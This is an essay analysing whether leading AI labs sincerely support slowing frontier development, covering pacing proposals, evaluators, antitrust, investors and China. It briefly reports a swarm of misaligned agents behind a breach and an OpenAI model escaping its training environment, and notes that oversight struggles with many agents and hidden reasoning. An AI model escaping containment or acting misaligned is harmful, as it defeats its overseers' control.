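Anthropic refused the Pentagon on its own, but the leading labs say none of them can slow down for long unless its rivals do too. One way to test this claim is to see whether they accept limits that bind every lab at once. Labs that cut safety only because their rivals won't stop should accept such limits, so a lab that rejected them would presumably have other reasons to hurry.

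Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares rival labs' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by racing but both would be better off if neither did. Even a self-interested lab in that position should welcome a rule that stops everyone, so voicing support for one doesn't show that a lab is public-spirited. Delaying a model is much stronger evidence because it requires a sacrifice, but only a law or an enforceable contract would stop the lab from changing its mind later.

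### From the July letter to the September accord

In June, Anthropic said it would favour a pause if several well-funded labs in several countries agreed to stop under the same conditions, as Fortune (2026) reported. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, quoted a passage in which Anthropic wrote that it "expected" to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so, which is weaker than promising to. In the same week, OpenAI argued that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", should set the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026)).

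The employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, followed in late July with 1,134 signatures. Fortune (2026) found its language careful and slightly vague. The letter calls for an international effort to develop tools for pacing, but it doesn't commit any company to slowing down, or even say that labs should slow down now. Some signers went further, including Leo Gao of OpenAI, who wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race."

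More specific proposals were already circulating, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Amodei had suggested an agency, like the one that certifies aircraft, with the power to test frontier models and halt a dangerous release. Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis wanted a body to review models before launch.

On September 12, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for a slowdown, for two reasons. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mostly because AI was helping to build AI, and the Hugging Face breach had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents could do. Amodei proposed three steps:

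1. Each lab gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast they advance, with government help where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic promised to take the first of the three steps whatever its rivals did. The other two steps remained proposals. Evaluators can report that a lab is going too fast, but their presence doesn't slow it down.

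*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes three of Amodei's rivals, who all responded to him within nine hours. Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right", Sam Altman agreed that frontier development needs to be paced, and Hassabis said the direction was correct but the details needed work. None of them named a speed or a date.

Altman did announce one decision that could cost OpenAI money, telling Fortune that the company would not sell shares to the public in 2026. He said it had too much safety work to do and would do it better as a private company. By the end of the month he said OpenAI would wait until it could "make confident safety decisions". A private company has no public share price to fall when it delays a model. But OpenAI was also seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*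 (Basu, 2026), and those investors want growth too. OpenAI also had a business reason to wait, because that same month it had to tell investors that its revenue was much lower than it had previously reported.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House accord on September 29. President Trump called the voluntary one-page document "morally binding". Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

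### What Anthropic does alone

Anthropic's October S-1 was more cautious than Amodei's essay. As Mowshowitz reads it, the only step towards pacing that the company will take by itself is to accept embedded evaluators. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* that the company also warned investors that its position on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". A shareholder could reasonably have concluded that Anthropic would not slow down before its rivals did.

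*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports Amodei's announcement that Anthropic was delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. The company wanted time to protect the finished model from theft and to improve its alignment work. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. That seems fair, given that the median lead on Epoch AI's index has recently lasted about seven weeks.

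This delay is better evidence than the summer's pauses, which followed accidents. Amodei said that no security incident, or credible fear of one, had prompted it. Still, the delay may have cost Anthropic less than it appears, because the company had recently been short of computing power and postponing a large training run frees chips for customers.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make future models more capable. It can still sell the model during that time. Amodei wants the law to require a similar wait of 60 to 90 days, according to a Reuters report relayed by Parekh.

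If a lab waits before using a new model for research, the effect on its progress depends on how much the model speeds up that research. If the model makes research 25% faster, a 14-day wait leaves the lab behind by 3.5 days of work at its old speed. The lab needs about three days at the new speed to make that up, so its next model arrives about three days late.

| Length of wait | Delay to the next model if the new one makes research 25% faster | Delay if the new one doubles the speed | Most rounds of self-improvement possible in a year |
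|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 3 days | 7 days | 26 |
| 60 days | 12 days | 30 days | 6 |
| 90 days | 18 days | 45 days | 4 |

*Illustrative, assuming that building the next model takes longer than the wait.*

So Anthropic's own rule barely slows the company at present. The last column shows why someone might want the rule anyway. If AI could one day build its successor in a week, a 90-day wait would allow four successors a year instead of 52, and people would have three months to study each. A 14-day wait would still allow 26.

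### The laws on offer

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants a federal law to include five elements: the wait, risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, and measures to pace the frontier as a whole. Amodei still opposes stopping or pausing AI development, calling it infeasible and undesirable.

A federal law could also weaken regulation if it overrode stronger state laws. Amodei says the federal law should be "primarily" a floor, leaving states free to go further in most areas. He also says obeying it should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm the company carelessly causes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points but thinks even the safety practices Anthropic wants others to copy are "woefully inadequate".

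Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed forcing a pause and making the most advanced AI illegal. Representative Ted Lieu linked the July letter to his proposed "kill-switch" bill. Amodei supports the Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills, which are meant to restrain China's AI development. Until Congress passes a law, no lab has a federal duty to slow down, and a lab that says it favors regulation can keep choosing which rules it supports.

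Even supporters disagree about what a pacing law would require. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complains that "no one knows what that means". He describes pacing as choosing the speed of AI development and adjusting it according to how well society is coping, without halting it. A law would have to name something to limit, such as the computing power in a training run or the time between models. But a limit on computing power would miss gains from better methods, and labs could get around a waiting period by using a model before they declare its training finished.

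### Checking that rivals have slowed

Labs can secretly train models for months, so an agreement would be worth little without inspection. The main proposed solution is embedded evaluators, who would check whether a lab keeps its commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. Amodei compares them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

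An evaluator with an employee's access could, for example, check the records of computing jobs to see whether researchers had used a new model before its waiting period ended. If one organisation had evaluators at every leading lab, it could tell each lab that the others were complying without revealing their methods. Models of pacing suggest this would help, because labs are more willing to hold back when they can quickly detect a rival speeding up.

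Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and OpenAI let in four organisations in November. Amodei would call this a race to the top. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then become much more interested in those practices. Anthropic announced its evaluators first, but the White House accord also called for outside evaluation, so OpenAI may have been responding to the government.

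*The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reports concern that some evaluators are too close to the industry and rely on the same pool of funders. A lab may also run thousands of AI agents at once, far more than a small team can watch, and newer models reveal less of their reasoning. Checking that a lab has postponed a huge training run should be easier than checking that its agents aren't improving the next model.

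### Competition law

If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to stop training for six months, their customers would wait longer for better products. American competition law restricts agreements like this between rivals. Courts treat some, such as price-fixing, as illegal however good the reasons for them. They judge others under the "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition.

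Felstead (2025) warns in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of prosecution could discourage even joint safety tests and information sharing. A joint pause is legally riskier still, because its purpose is to hold back products. Amodei acknowledges that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" without government support.

There are at least two ways around this. Another article in Lawfare suggests that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission update their guidance to promise leniency, by saying they will judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. It also recommends legal safe harbours for specified kinds of cooperation. Guidance would help with shared research, but labs might not trust it to cover a six-month halt, since it wouldn't bind the courts.

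A statute would be simpler, because if Congress ordered every lab to wait 60 days, the labs would be obeying the law rather than making a deal. A lab also doesn't need anyone's permission to slow down alone and hope that others copy it, which is roughly what Anthropic did in November. So competition law is a good reason not to sign a private pact, but it doesn't explain why a lab would oppose legislation or refuse to delay its own model.

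### Investors who expect growth

Mills cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that companies will spend more than $7 trillion scaling AI over the next five years, and argues that labs must outpace their competitors to earn a profit on that investment. A rule that applies to every lab removes part of this pressure.

Labs would still have to pay for compute during a joint slowdown. If Anthropic's compute commitments fell due evenly over about two decades, it would owe around $5 billion for six weeks, whether or not it was training a model. The company could use the chips for safety research, but it would struggle to rent them out if every lab slowed down. None of the pacing proposals covers who would pay for idle capacity. Governments could phase limits in slowly enough for labs to adjust their contracts, though a gradual limit may come too late if AI is speeding up its own development.

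Investors may tolerate short delays better than executives fear. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after Amodei revealed the postponed training run and the 14-day wait. However, traders might have liked the prospect of rules that also bind competitors, and one morning of trading is weak evidence of how they would react to a year's delay.

### The White House and China

Trump has rejected a general slowdown. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President Vance praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them. Yet officials have delayed individual models that they thought were dangerous. In the summer, after restricting Anthropic's models, they made OpenAI postpone the full release of GPT-5.6 and offer it in restricted tiers.

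The accord mentions possible future "laws or regulations", so it doesn't rule them out. Lotz expects the balance of power in Washington to shift soon, but a new Congress would still need the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses to pass a law. States could act without him, unless a federal bill overrides them.

China is the harder problem, because American law can't slow Chinese labs directly. Amodei accepts that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. He also thinks that "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of ability would greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used the time well. These two statements are hard to reconcile if the American lead is six to nine months, as David Sacks estimated. If American labs took a year longer than planned to reach some level of ability and Chinese labs kept to their schedule, the Chinese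 labs would get there three to six months before the American ones.

Amodei proposes tightening controls on chips, which would lengthen the lead, while seeking an agreement with Beijing. The United States and China have taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents. A hotline helps with accidents but can't verify a slowdown, and no one has proposed a way to put evaluators inside Chinese labs that both governments would plausibly accept. Anthropic's June report mentioned treaties on intermediate-range missiles as a loose model, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. But a training run leaves much less for inspectors to see than missiles, which they can count.

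### Do the leaders want to freeze the race?

Sacks responded to Amodei's September essay by challenging OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. Otherwise, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". Regulatory capture means that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself, often by making it harder for newcomers to compete.

The leading labs have something to gain from a slowdown, since it would help them keep their lead. Testing and auditing also cost a small lab a larger share of its revenue than they cost a big one, and limits on Chinese developers would protect American prices from cheaper models that customers can run themselves. Berkowitz adds that labs may hope to avoid harsher rules, like Sanders's, by endorsing moderate ones.

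Other critics doubt Amodei's motives in particular. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* says his fears "conveniently crush his competition". Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that Anthropic published its June warning only days after filing confidentially to sell shares. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American he thought Amodei wanted to keep going "full speed ahead".

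But a wait before using a new model for research would burden the labs whose models are most useful for research and let slower labs catch up, rather than keep the labs in their current order. A leading lab that wanted a rule to protect its position could easily find a better one. Musk may have liked the essay partly because his own lab was about eight months behind in the spring.

The details of what a lab supports are a better guide to its motives than whether it says it wants to slow down.

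| Choice | What a lab seeking an advantage would do | What a worried lab would do | What Anthropic has done |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws | Ask for one weak federal law that overrides them | Ask for a federal minimum | Amodei wants a floor, with exceptions he leaves open |
| Lawsuits | Ask for protection if it follows the rules | Stay responsible for careless harm | Amodei rejects such protection |
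| Evaluators | Choose friendly ones and limit their access | Give them wide access and let them criticise | It has begun to give them employee-like access |
| Slowing before a law | Slow down only when it is cheap | Slow down as much as it can afford | A delay of at least six weeks and a 14-day wait |

Anthropic looks more like the worried lab in each row, but the first two rows describe an essay, which costs the company nothing until Congress acts on it. The last row is the most informative but also the most ambiguous, since outsiders don't know what the delay cost Anthropic or how much more it could have afforded. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, told Mills that top labs should stop using their vast computing power to improve models. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has come close to doing that.

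OpenAI's record is harder to interpret. It stopped some training twice after accidents and gave evaluators access, but its main measure of success was time-discounted revenue, which counts for more the sooner it arrives. A lab that mostly wanted to slow down probably wouldn't have chosen that measure.

If a lab took Sacks's dare and slowed down alone, that would be evidence of its sincerity. Refusing wouldn't prove the lab cynical, because it might sincerely believe that a careless rival would take its place.

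### Have labs slowed down since September?

Releases have not slowed. OpenAI released GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 between September and mid-November, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. On the day OpenAI signed the White House accord, it announced many products designed to make its AI more independent.

Spending has kept growing too. Estimates of Anthropic's compute commitments rose by nearly $100 billion between its October filing and the November amendment, though the two figures may not count exactly the same contracts. OpenAI has cut its fundraising target because investors were reluctant, not because it wanted fewer chips. Labs agree to buy chips years ahead, so a lab that had sincerely decided to slow down in September would still be paying for chips it had already agreed to buy.

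Training is the only area where labs have shown some sign of restraint. OpenAI paused after a model escaped from its training environment in September, and Anthropic's postponement runs from November to January. Pretraining happens months before release, so the delay could not yet have affected the models customers use.

It is also small next to the acceleration that prompted it. METR estimates that Anthropic is progressing at twice its old speed. At that rate, a lab that stopped all its work for six weeks would still make about 92 weeks of progress in a year, measured at the old pace. Amodei had warned readers in September that progress would "still seem fast" under his plan.
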